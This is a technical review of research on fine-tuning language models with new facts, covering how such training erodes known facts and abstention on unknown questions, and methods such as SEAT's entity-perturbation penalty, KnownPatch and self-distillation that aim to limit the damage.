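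They also trained copies on the same 16,000 examples while freezing parts of the model. When only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, could change, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts. When only the feed-forward layers, the model's other main component, could change, it learned 94.1% of the new facts and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell to 78.2%. In this experiment, training on new facts did little to reduce held-out accuracy unless the model also learned them.

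### When every fact of one type is new

The share of new facts in the whole training set can be a poor guide to the damage they cause. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the damage depends on how new facts are spread across question types. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people by further pre-training on short biographies, then used 1,000 for known training questions and the other 1,000 for the test. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

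They then replaced all the known facts of one type with unknown ones, which changed a quarter of the training set. Training on unknown birth years reduced accuracy on the birth years of known people from 54.9% to 25.2%. Each of the other three types also lost about half its accuracy or more when its known facts were replaced. Types that kept their known training facts lost at most 3.2 points.

These starting scores are low for facts the model is supposed to know. Even after training only on known facts, the model answered 44% to 65% of the test questions correctly, depending on the question type. The researchers had varied how often each test person's biography appeared, so many of these facts would probably count as MaybeKnown or worse.

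Next, the researchers replaced between 5% and 80% of the known facts of one type with unknown facts. They kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set in the KeepKnown condition and deleted them in the RemoveKnown condition. For example, if each type starts with 1,000 questions and 5% of the birth years become unknown, KeepKnown has 50 unknown and 950 known birth years, while RemoveKnown has only the 50 unknown ones. Both also have 3,000 known facts of other types, so the overall share of unknown facts is similar, at 1.25% in KeepKnown and 1.6% in RemoveKnown. But at low replacement rates, accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell only gradually under KeepKnown and severely under RemoveKnown.

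A likely reason is that known examples train the model to use the name in the question. If every birth year in the training data is new, the model has no stored year to retrieve for any of the names, so at first it can only learn to produce a plausible year whenever a question has that form. It may then do the same for people it knows. The researchers' measurements of attention to the names fit this explanation. But RemoveKnown also trains the model on far fewer birth-year questions, which may explain part of the gap. Training a copy on 50 known birth years and no unknown ones would show how much of the gap this explains.

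Developers who tune a model for a specific domain should therefore check the share of new facts within each type of question. If only 2% of the facts in a hospital's training set are new, but that 2% includes every drug dose in the set, the training could still damage the model's knowledge of other doses.

Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts from EntityQuestions, where the affected type lost an average of 37% of its accuracy compared with a copy trained on known facts. The losses also occurred in larger models. With the invented people, the affected type lost 81% of its accuracy in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B after a single epoch.

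The researchers also tested KnownPatch, a remedy that puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. In the main test, the first 80% of the examples were all unknown and the last 20% were all known. On known facts, the patched model did nearly as well as one trained only on known facts, and better than one that saw the same examples in random order. A 5% patch still gave a substantial advantage over random order. The patch also helped with types of fact it did not include, so it does more than remind the model of particular answers. However, the scores cover only known facts and do not measure how many of the new facts the model still remembered after the patch, which a team fine-tuning to teach new facts would need to know.

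### An early collapse in a small model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked the loss step by step in a very small model with 44 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Its predictions about the original people became much worse within the first few hundred updates, when it had learned very little about the new people. Adding more new people made this decline larger. The model eventually learned about the new people, but much more slowly than it forgot the original ones.

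The researchers also tried replay, which mixes old training material into the new. Replay reduced the final loss and helped the model recover old facts, but it did not prevent the early drop. The model still got some details of the original people right even at the low point, when its average prediction error was close to that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

Fine-tuning on people already in the pre-training data had a very different effect. In a separate run, the researchers pre-trained a model on 128,000 people, 120,000 of whom appeared less often than the rest. The model got about half of the details right for these 120,000. Fine-tuning on the same group raised its accuracy to nearly 70%, without the sudden drop. This agrees with the finding that MaybeKnown facts are good training material.

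### What the comparisons show about cause

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that new facts cause much of the loss. Copies of the same model went through the same kind of training, and those that received new facts forgot more. In the experiments with real facts, something other than newness could explain the difference, because the facts a model doesn't know tend to concern obscure subjects and may differ from known facts in other ways. The experiments with invented people largely rule this out, because the researchers chose which people the model would know.

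It is less clear whether a model must learn the new facts before it loses old ones. The results of Gekhman and Kaplan suggest that it must, but Zucchet's model forgot first and learned later. In the study by Dang and colleagues, the loss did not grow as the model learned more new facts. The affected type had lost 52% of its accuracy after one epoch and 49% after 20, while the share of unknown training facts the model had learned rose from about half after three epochs to more than 95% after 20.

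Training on an entirely new type of fact doesn't always do such quick damage, though. Gekhman's model trained only on Unknown facts still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions at its best point in training. Dang's and Zucchet's models may have forgotten faster because they had learned their old facts from synthetic biographies, and such facts may be easier to forget than those that appear in many kinds of text. If so, the experiments with invented people may exaggerate how fast a commercial model would forget, although they give the cleanest evidence that training on new facts causes forgetting.

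Most of the models were also small, and nearly all the training facts fit on one line. A medical or legal reply can run to several paragraphs and mix known claims with new ones, so filtering out the new claims is much harder than deleting a question. Kaplan and colleagues came closer to ordinary data by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below the base model's starting accuracy, and the smaller figure matters more to someone deciding whether to replace the base model. The comparison did not include a copy trained on Alpaca without the new facts, so it does not show that those facts caused the fall.

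### What happens to refusals

The main experiments above give little evidence about whether fine-tuning makes models stop declining questions, partly because the models in the Gekhman and Dang experiments had never learned to decline them as an assistant does.

Pletenev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which initially declined to answer 3,189 of their 21,036 questions (15%). They trained it on new facts for ten epochs with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. The model declined 758 questions after training on one new fact and none after training on ten.

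Very few of the lost refusals became reliable answers. In the run with ten new facts, 111 facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown, and the original model had declined to answer about a fifth of these. The model therefore gained around 23 reliable answers in place of 3,189 refusals. In the runs with ten new facts and few or no known ones, the model also began to repeat itself, answering "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times.

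When the researchers added ten known facts to the single new one, refusals fell from 758 to zero, so the amount of new knowledge was not the main cause of the drop. Training on known facts can also reduce refusals, presumably because every training example still ends in an answer. A team that removes all unknown facts from its data may therefore protect the model's knowledge but still lose its refusals.

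Adding known facts did not reliably protect old knowledge here either. Of the 2,732 facts that were HighlyKnown at the start, 314 became Unknown after training on 100 new facts, and 618 became Unknown when the researchers added ten known facts for each new one. The extra examples meant many more training updates, which may explain the difference. A lighter mixture, with one known fact per new fact, usually reduced the number of facts that moved to a less reliable class. Because the training set grew with the number of new facts, this study, unlike Gekhman's, cannot isolate the effect of their share.

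Gekhman and colleagues tried to teach abstention directly by taking a training set that was half known and half Unknown and replacing the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". At its best point in training, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. With these replacements, training for the full 50 epochs no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered.

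But correct answers fell to about 36% of all test questions, because the tuned model also declined some it could have answered. It declined 41% of the questions, though only 33% were Unknown, so at least 8% of the test questions were ones that the base model could sometimes answer but the tuned model declined.

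## Experiments that replace the subject's name with an invented one

Shen and colleagues tried to protect abstention without the refusals that Gekhman's team added to the training data to teach it. They copied each training question, replaced the subject's name in the copy with an invented one, and penalised the model when its response to the copy moved away from the base model's. They call the name swap entity perturbation. Their full training method, SEAT (sparse entity-aware tuning), also freezes most of the model's parameters.

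### One training example, step by step

In the contract question about the address of Wnzatj SAS, the answer is 941 Tncnje Way. A model can fit this example just as well if it also learns to produce an address for any company. That would be spillover, in which training on one subject affects answers about similar subjects.

A perturbed copy of the example changes the name to, for example, Plodrk SAS and keeps every other word. This name does not appear in the model's training data, so the tuned model should still decline to answer, as the base model does. The table gives made-up probabilities for the first token of the reply. Both tuned models have learned the address of Wnzatj SAS, but only model B still declines to give one for Plodrk SAS.

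| Company in the question | Model | "I", opening a refusal | "941" | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wnzatj SAS | Base | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| Wnzatj SAS | Tuned A and tuned B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Plodrk SAS | Base | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| Plodrk SAS | Tuned A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plodrk SAS | Tuned B | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

On the Plodrk question, the KL divergence from the base model is 2.09 nats for model A and 0.01 for model B. On the Wnzatj question it is 4.43 nats for both, but that is the change the training was meant to make, so SEAT does not penalise it. The whole loss is

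L = L_FT + γ × KL(p_base‖p_tuned)

L_FT is the ordinary training loss on the original examples, which falls as the correct replies become more probable. The KL term uses only the perturbed copies, and its weight, γ, was 1 in all the experiments. For the first token, L_FT is −ln 0.98, or 0.02, for both models. Adding the KL term gives a total of 2.11 for model A and 0.03 for model B, so training pushes the model towards B. The KL term also requires the base model's probabilities, so training takes more memory and computing time.

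Whether the model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply. The perturbed copy keeps the original answer, so a comparison at a later position may measure what each model would write after "941". By then the reply is already an address, and both models will probably continue it as one.

### Freezing most of the parameters

The other half of SEAT is a mask, a list m with a zero or a one for every parameter. Each training update then takes the form

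θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L)

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a parameter with a zero in the mask never changes. Shen and colleagues filled the mask at random, with zeros for 80% of the parameters. That leaves about 1.6 billion of Llama3's eight billion parameters free to change.

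The mask limits how far training can move the model overall, which keeps its internal activations closer to the base model's. The penalty specifically discourages the model from answering questions about strangers as if those people were in the training data.

The number of trainable parameters cannot be the whole reason the mask helps. The LoRA adapter in the same study had rank 8 and far fewer than 1.6 billion trainable parameters, yet the LoRA copy trained on the contracts stopped abstaining entirely. The mask may help because it leaves most entries of the weight matrices unchanged, whereas an adapter can alter every entry of the matrices it is attached to, however few parameters it has.

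### What the experiments found

Shen and colleagues tested SEAT on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tuned each model on three datasets, the PISTOL contracts, the TOFU authors and the recent news events, and ran every experiment three times. They compared SEAT with six other methods:

- full fine-tuning;
- LoRA;
- CLoRA, a version of LoRA that restricts changes to the model's outputs;
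- elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that matter for an earlier skill, here refusing;
- R-Tuning;
- replay, which mixed in an equal share of examples of proper refusal.

Full fine-tuning, LoRA, CLoRA, elastic weight consolidation and R-Tuning left abstention rates below 5% after training on the contracts or the news and below 20% after training on the authors. Only replay came close to SEAT, and only in some settings. The next table gives Llama3's scores after training on the contracts. Each score is the share of the 187 questions about nonexistent things on which human judges found a valid abstention.

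| Training method | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Full fine-tuning with the perturbation penalty | 63.0% |
| Random mask, no penalty | 80.6% |
| Replay | 80.6% |
| SEAT (mask and penalty) | 95.4% |

Shen and colleagues report relative gains of 18% to 101%. SEAT's abstention rate of 95.4% is 18% higher than replay's 80.6%, or 14.8 percentage points. A 101% gain means that abstention slightly more than doubled, which is possible only from a starting rate below 50%. Replay's rate was below 50% on the TOFU authors.

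SEAT's mask and penalty each help on their own. The mask alone failed on 19.4% of the questions and the penalty alone on 37%. If those failures were independent, both would fail on about 7% of the questions. SEAT, which combines the two, did slightly better, failing on 4.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method and used twice as high a rate with the mask as without it.

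The choice of mask matters much less when the penalty is used. Shen and colleagues also tried freezing either the smallest 80% of the parameters or the 80% they estimated to be most important for abstention. These masks gave 85.8% and 90.5% without the penalty, both better than the random mask, and 94.7% and 94.1% with it. On 187 questions, the gap between 95.4% and 94.1% is two or three questions, too few to rank the masks.

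These scores may be slightly too high. The researchers found that freezing 80% of the parameters worked best by measuring abstention on the same 187 questions, which they also used to estimate which parameters were important. A setting chosen on the test questions usually does somewhat worse on new ones.

This worry applies less to the tests on other datasets. Models trained on the contracts were asked about the TOFU authors, and models trained on the TOFU authors were asked about the contracts. With SEAT, the abstention rate was between 91% and 96% for both models. One question was when Jaime Vasquez, a TOFU author, recognised his inclination towards writing. After training on contracts, the fully tuned copy of Llama3 answered "16", the LoRA copy "1983" and the copy with only a mask "14". The SEAT copy gave the same reply as the base model, word for word, apologising and saying that it couldn't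 find anyone of that name.

The tuned models still answered 99.1% of easy factual questions correctly, so SEAT did not achieve this abstention through widespread refusal. The Llama3 copy trained on contracts rose from 51.0% to 57.6% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and fell from 76.3% to 74.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But these totals could hide lost facts if the model also answered other questions correctly for the first time. Shen and colleagues did not sort the questions by how well the base model knew them, so SEAT's effect on held-out known facts remains largely unknown.

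The ablations also lack a convincing control for the name swap. The study needs a copy with the same mask and the same KL penalty on unaltered questions to show that the invented names matter, and not just the penalty. An earlier version of the paper, *Don't Make It Up*, lists such a copy, but its three scores match those of the copy with a mask and no penalty to the third decimal place. The penalty should have changed the scores, because it holds the model to its old refusals on the same questions it is learning to answer. The table may list one run twice.

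### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a replication of SEAT or a direct reply to it, but there is independent evidence for the problem it addresses. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer each question correctly, then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with how the models did. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a question it gets right than to one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

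Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered AUROC in six. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on facts from TriviaQA and tested on questions left out of the training. Accuracy on those questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519, which means the model was barely better than chance at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

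Fu and colleagues repair the damage differently from SEAT, by retraining the model's judgement after it has learned the new facts, with its current right and wrong answers as labels. This retraining raised AUROC above the base model's level in all seven models and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The base model's judgement can be out of date after fine-tuning, because the tuned model has learned new facts. SEAT avoids this problem by applying its penalty only to invented subjects, about which the tuned model should have learned nothing.

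Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used name replacement for nearly the opposite purpose in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders throughout pre-training so that the models would not attach facts to names. When given retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 63.4 and abstained on 17% of questions, while an ordinary model with the same training budget scored 52.8 and abstained on 10%. Without the passages, the factual answers of models trained this way were close to random. The approach suits a system that always looks things up, but it would not help a team that wants a tuned model to keep what the base model knew.

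### Whether the invented names are convincing enough

Shen and colleagues generated the replacement names at random for all three datasets, and their 187 test questions also contain random strings. The penalty could therefore have taught the model little more than to respond as the base model does whenever a prompt contains a nonsense word.

A result in the earlier version of the paper fits this suspicion. That version scored abstention by how closely a reply resembled standard refusals. A perfect refusal scored about 0.65, and a reply that scored below 0.5 was usually not a refusal. With full fine-tuning on the contracts, adding the perturbation penalty raised Llama3's score on the questions with random strings from 0.293 to 0.504. On the TOFU authors, who have ordinary names, the score with the penalty was only 0.324. When combined with the mask, however, the penalty raised the score on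 the TOFU authors from 0.421 to 0.603. The suspicion therefore has some support for the penalty alone and much less for SEAT as a whole.

Still, authors' lives and sales contracts are very different subjects. Neither the switch between them nor the 187 questions covers the harder case, which is an ordinary-looking name in exactly the kind of question the model trained on, such as a new politician in a question modelled on the news data.

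Kaplan and colleagues give a reason to think that resemblance matters. They taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places and varied only how the places' names looked. Some names were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Others combined pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Two further sets lay in between, with one or two pieces of each realistic name replaced by random characters. The model learned the new facts in every case, but the drop in its accuracy on real places grew steadily with resemblance:

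| Invented names | Drop in accuracy on held-out known facts (points) |
|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the drop reached 39 points for realistic names and stayed at or below four points for random identifiers. The experiment measured lost facts rather than lost abstentions, and it varied the names in the training data, but the result suggests that training on one name affects other names more when they look alike. Contract parties such as Wnzatj SAS and Plodrk SAS look alike, and random strings resemble them. Random strings look much less like Rosen Zhelyazkov, the Bulgarian prime minister in the news data, so a penalty that uses only random strings may not protect another plausible Bulgarian name.

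Untuned models are also sensitive to how an invented name looks. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that used software packages that do not exist. The models treated the packages as real on 94% of prompts when the names were plausible inventions for npm, the JavaScript package collection, but on only 14% when they were misspellings of real package names. Misspellings are also easier to handle because the model can infer which package the user meant, but the gap is so large that a test made of odd-looking names can give a very optimistic result.

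Plausible invented names are easy to make. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined parts of real terms and titles into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and academic papers. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on the invented names correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real names, but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones. Plausible invented names are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the obscure real subjects that a specialist user is likely to ask about.

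### Preserving the wrong behaviour

A KL penalty also preserves the base model's mistakes, so SEAT's value depends on how often the base model declines to answer questions about invented names. In *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B answered such questions 7.3% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1%, Mistral 7B 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%, averaged over the full set. If SEAT preserved Gemma 3's behavior perfectly, the tuned model would still invent answers to nearly three quarters of them.

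Shen and colleagues tested SEAT on Qwen2.5-7B and a slightly older relative of Llama 3.1 8B. These models are close to the two that were best at abstaining among the six that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B abstained less reliably on some types of question. When Jung and Gonen asked it what an invented technical term meant, it supplied a meaning 26.4% of the time, but when they asked when the term originated, it gave a date only 0.9% of the time. If a team's users mostly ask for definitions, preserving the model's existing behavior would preserve the higher of these two error rates.

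A simple precaution is to apply the penalty only to perturbed questions that the base model declines to answer. If the base model seldom declines, a team could briefly train it to refuse and use the result as the reference instead. Shi restored abstention with just 60 training updates, which suggests that this would take little compute, though the new reference model could pass on any over-refusal it had learned.

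A more basic objection is that some training is supposed to change the model's answers about names it has never seen. Suppose a company's data includes the question "The Leeds office wants to buy a £700 printer. Who has to approve it?" The answer is the regional finance lead, under a company-wide rule. If a perturbed copy replaces Leeds with an invented town, the answer should stay the same. The base model has never seen the rule and would probably reply that it depends on the company's policy. The penalty would keep the tuned model close to that reply, making it harder for the model to learn the rule.

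*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that models readily extend what they learn to new people. The researchers trained five models on where each of a set of fictitious people lived and which language some of them spoke, then tested the models on the language of the rest. The correct language ranked at or very near the top of the candidates, with average ranks between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 is first place. The models also picked up arbitrary links, such as one between a person's profession and a colour, but these were weaker, with average ranks between 0.15 and 4.55. Four example people per link were enough for the models to learn it.

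Huang and colleagues argue that a single mechanism produces both useful and false inferences. If they are right, a penalty that discourages a model from applying what it learned to new names will probably weaken both. SEAT's experiments could not have revealed this problem, because an invented company's address or an invented author's birthplace is a fact about that subject alone. A team with mixed data should perturb only examples whose answer depends on who or what the subject is. It should also hold out some questions that apply a rule to a new name, and check that the tuned model answers them.

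### Using the name swap as a test

A tester can also use perturbed questions on a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, without a penalty. The closest precedent comes from model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models on questions about nearby real subjects. For example, after an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the test could include a question about Montesquieu's native language.

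Some damage appeared only when the prompt mentioned the edited fact first. On the plain questions, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ranked the correct answer above the edited one 83% of the time before any edit and 79% of the time after edits with a method called ROME. When each prompt began with a statement of the edited fact, the score fell by 20 points for the unedited model, to 63%, and by 46 points for the edited one, to 33%. A tester should therefore ask about an invented neighbour both alone and after a mention of the trained subject, as might happen in a conversation.

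None of these studies measured lost abstentions on matched pairs of a trained name and an invented neighbour, so this procedure extends their methods. For each of, say, 200 training questions, the tester writes a copy about a plausible invented subject and keeps it out of training. If the team used SEAT, the test names must differ from the names used in its penalty, or the test will only confirm that training reduced its own loss. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions for every evaluation so that none can leak into a model's training data, and a tester who reuses this procedure should do the same.

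Suppose the base model abstains on 190 of the 200 copies. After tuning, the model answers 184 of the 200 original questions correctly, but it also answers 57 of the 190 copies it used to abstain on. It has learned 92% of the new facts and lost 30% of its abstentions. The tester needs both figures because a model that learned nothing would keep all its abstentions.

If the model wrongly gives 941 Tncnje Way as the address of Plodrk SAS, it has probably confused the two companies. If it gives another wrong address, it has more likely learned to answer questions of this form with an address. Shen and colleagues saw the second error when they asked for the delivery address in a contract that was not in the training data. The fully tuned Llama3 answered "953 Aupudl Street", which follows the style of the addresses it had trained on. The copy with only a mask gave a street in Brussels, and the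 SEAT copy declined to answer.

The tester should also report the mean KL divergence on the copies, from the base model to the tuned one, but never by itself. Suppose the base model opens its refusals with "I" 96% of the time and "Sorry" 2% of the time, and tuning changes these to 5% and 93%. The divergence at the first token is 2.76 nats, although the model still refuses. Suppose instead that the base model refuses with probability 0.55 and answers with probability 0.45, and tuning swaps these probabilities. The divergence is only 0.02 nats, but the most probable reply has changed from a refusal to an invented answer.

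Two papers on model editing offer ways to make the divergence easier to interpret. *KLOD* (2026) reports the divergence over the prompt separately from the divergence over the answer, which includes the prediction of the answer's first token. For abstention, it makes sense to report the divergence at that first token by itself too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds the overlap between the two models' most probable tokens. In the "Sorry" example, the top two tokens swap places, which hints that the change is mostly in wording.

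A single average also doesn't show how far the spillover reaches. *RippleBench* (2025) measures the side effects of unlearning with questions at increasing distance from the target topic, to show where the damage fades. For the contract model, the nearest questions would ask for the address of an invented company in a similar contract. Questions about that company's founder would be further away, and questions about an invented author further still. If the model fails to abstain only on the nearest questions, more varied training questions might be enough to fix it. If it fails at every distance, it has probably stopped abstaining in general.

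Names are harder to replace in real documents. The software that Cohen and colleagues used to find names missed an estimated 10% to 13% of the mentions in their training text, and it treated "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as different people. A description can also identify someone without a name. If an altered patient record still contains the original surname or case number somewhere, the tuned model may identify the patient and answer correctly, and the tester will wrongly count a lost abstention. The same mistake in SEAT's training data would penalise the model for learning a fact it was supposed to learn. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the altered records before relying on either the penalty or the test.

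## Experiments that hold the model to its earlier outputs

Kaplan and colleagues use the same kind of penalty as SEAT, but their purpose is to stop a model from losing known facts while it learns new ones. They compute the penalty on the training questions themselves, without invented names, and call the method self-distillation. In distillation, a student model trains to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. Here the teacher is an earlier copy of the student.

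### An earlier copy as teacher

The researchers trained the base model for one epoch on known facts only, which taught it the question-and-answer format. They froze that copy as the teacher and went on training the student on the full mixture of known and unknown facts, with this loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ)

L_distill(θ) = τ² × the mean, over token positions, of KL(softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ))

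Here θ denotes the student's parameters and L_task is the ordinary next-token loss. Each z is a list of logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature τ is 0.5, as in SLiCK's sampling. This squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so the penalty depends mostly on tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. The weight λ is 1.

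The two loss terms agree on most known facts, because the teacher already gives the correct answer, but they conflict on new facts, which the teacher does not know. Suppose a training example places a village in Greece, and the teacher gives Greece a probability of 0.1, Italy 0.6 and Spain 0.3. The table shows the loss for three possible students, treating each country name as one token.

| Student | Greece | Italy | Spain | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
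|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| Typical of ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| Lowest total loss | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

The best student puts Greece first but keeps Italy well ahead of Spain. This is no accident of the numbers. Where the total loss is lowest, the student's probability q for the new answer satisfies

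1 − q = λτ(Q − P)

where Q and P are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that answer after the squaring. Q − P cannot exceed 1, so with these settings q is at least 0.5, and the greedy answer is the new fact. That helps to explain how a model can learn facts its teacher lacks. It also means the model may hold them less firmly. A student like the one in the last row would name the wrong country in 39% of random draws at a temperature of 1, which a test of greedy answers would miss.

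### How many facts it saves

With a self-distillation penalty, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 90.8% accuracy on held-out known facts, about two points below the 93% peak, while ordinary fine-tuning had lost 15 points. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts with the penalty and 94.6% without it. A stricter comparison is with the copy trained only on known facts, which ended at 95.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning ended about 18 points below that copy, and the penalty prevented about 13 points of that loss. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty kept accuracy at about 95%, while ordinary fine-tuning ended at 85% to 86%.

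The benefit was larger for facts the model knew less reliably. The small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown questions ended at about 58% with the penalty and 43% without it.

The student had a head start because it spent its first epoch on known facts alone. That cannot fully explain how well it kept old facts, since weaker penalties preserved fewer of them. A stronger penalty (λ = 1.5) preserved more, but the student took much longer to learn the new facts. When the researchers used the untouched base model as the teacher, the penalty held the student to a model that had not yet learned the format, and the student learned new facts slowly and kept the fewest old ones. Using later snapshots as the teacher also worked less well than using the one taken after a single epoch.

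Other methods restrict the model's weights instead of its outputs. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and an L2 penalty pulls them towards an earlier snapshot. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same, but mainly for the weights that matter to old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tuned each method and compared the results on the same data:

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
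|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 towards a snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Making EWC much stronger raised its score on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. EWC was at some disadvantage because it needs the old training data to estimate which weights matter, and the researchers had to use a sample of the known training facts in place of the pre-training text.

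They also tested which part of the output has to stay fixed, this time using 10,000 invented places with realistic names. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, kept the loss to about three points. With 76 random tokens, the loss was about ten points, the same as with no penalty. The part that has to stay fixed is evidently the short list of plausible answers, such as Italy and Spain in the example above.

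### Keeping old facts by not learning new ones

Training only parts of the feed-forward layers gave results between those of ordinary fine-tuning and the attention-only copy, which learned almost no new facts. Training one part taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and kept accuracy on old ones at 91.8%, while training another taught it 24.2% and kept accuracy at 88.3%. Freezing, like early stopping, is therefore suitable only when the model does not need to learn new facts.

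The reliability of the attention-only recipe is less clear. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that training must be limited to a single component of it. Their figures for the small model conflict with this, since training the whole block did slightly better than training any single component. A team that relies on freezing should check the result on its own model.

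Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on the 15,000 Alpaca instructions. They scored the quality of the replies with AlpacaEval, in which a second model compares each reply with a reference reply.

| Training on Alpaca | Held-out facts at the end | Gap from the peak (points) | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 7.4 | 50.5% |
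| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 1.7 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 0.9 | 47.2% |

The researchers measured the drops for all three runs from a single peak of 86.9%, which the ordinary run reached after three epochs. The other two runs never got that high, and both ended above the base model, so their gaps of 1.7 and 0.9 points are not really losses. Stopping the ordinary run at its third epoch would have kept slightly more facts than either remedy, though its replies might have been worse at that point. The test also has only 229 factual questions, and self-distillation and attention-only training differ by two of them. The 13-question difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning is better evidence.

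### Why this penalty may not protect refusals

Shen and colleagues apply SEAT's penalty to invented names, so it doesn't conflict with the training answers. Self-distillation covers the real training questions, including those about new facts, so each question pulls the student toward both the training answer and the teacher's output. The two methods also use different reference models. SEAT uses the base model, whose refusals are intact, while self-distillation uses a teacher that has already been trained for an epoch on examples that all end in an answer.

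Such a teacher may have stopped declining questions before the penalty begins, in which case self-distillation could train the model to keep answering everything. Pletenev's model lost all its refusals after training on ten new facts, and adding known facts to the training did not restore them. Kaplan and colleagues tested only for lost facts, so their results don't show whether self-distillation preserves refusals. Shen and colleagues tested SEAT mainly for lost abstentions, so there is less evidence on whether it prevents the loss of known facts.

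A team could combine the two methods, using the one-epoch copy as the teacher on training questions and the base model as the teacher on questions with invented names. Neither group tried this, and the combined penalties might slow learning more than either one alone.

### Teachers that have the new facts

In a related group of methods, called on-policy training, the student trains on replies it wrote itself. One form is reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if they earn a reward, for instance for being correct. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

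The researchers attribute this to smaller changes in the outputs. To test the idea, they trained a small image network to sort digits into odd and even, a task with many different correct outputs. Ordinary training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. But a factual question, such as which country a village is in, usually has only one right answer, and if the model never produces it, there is no correct reply to reward.

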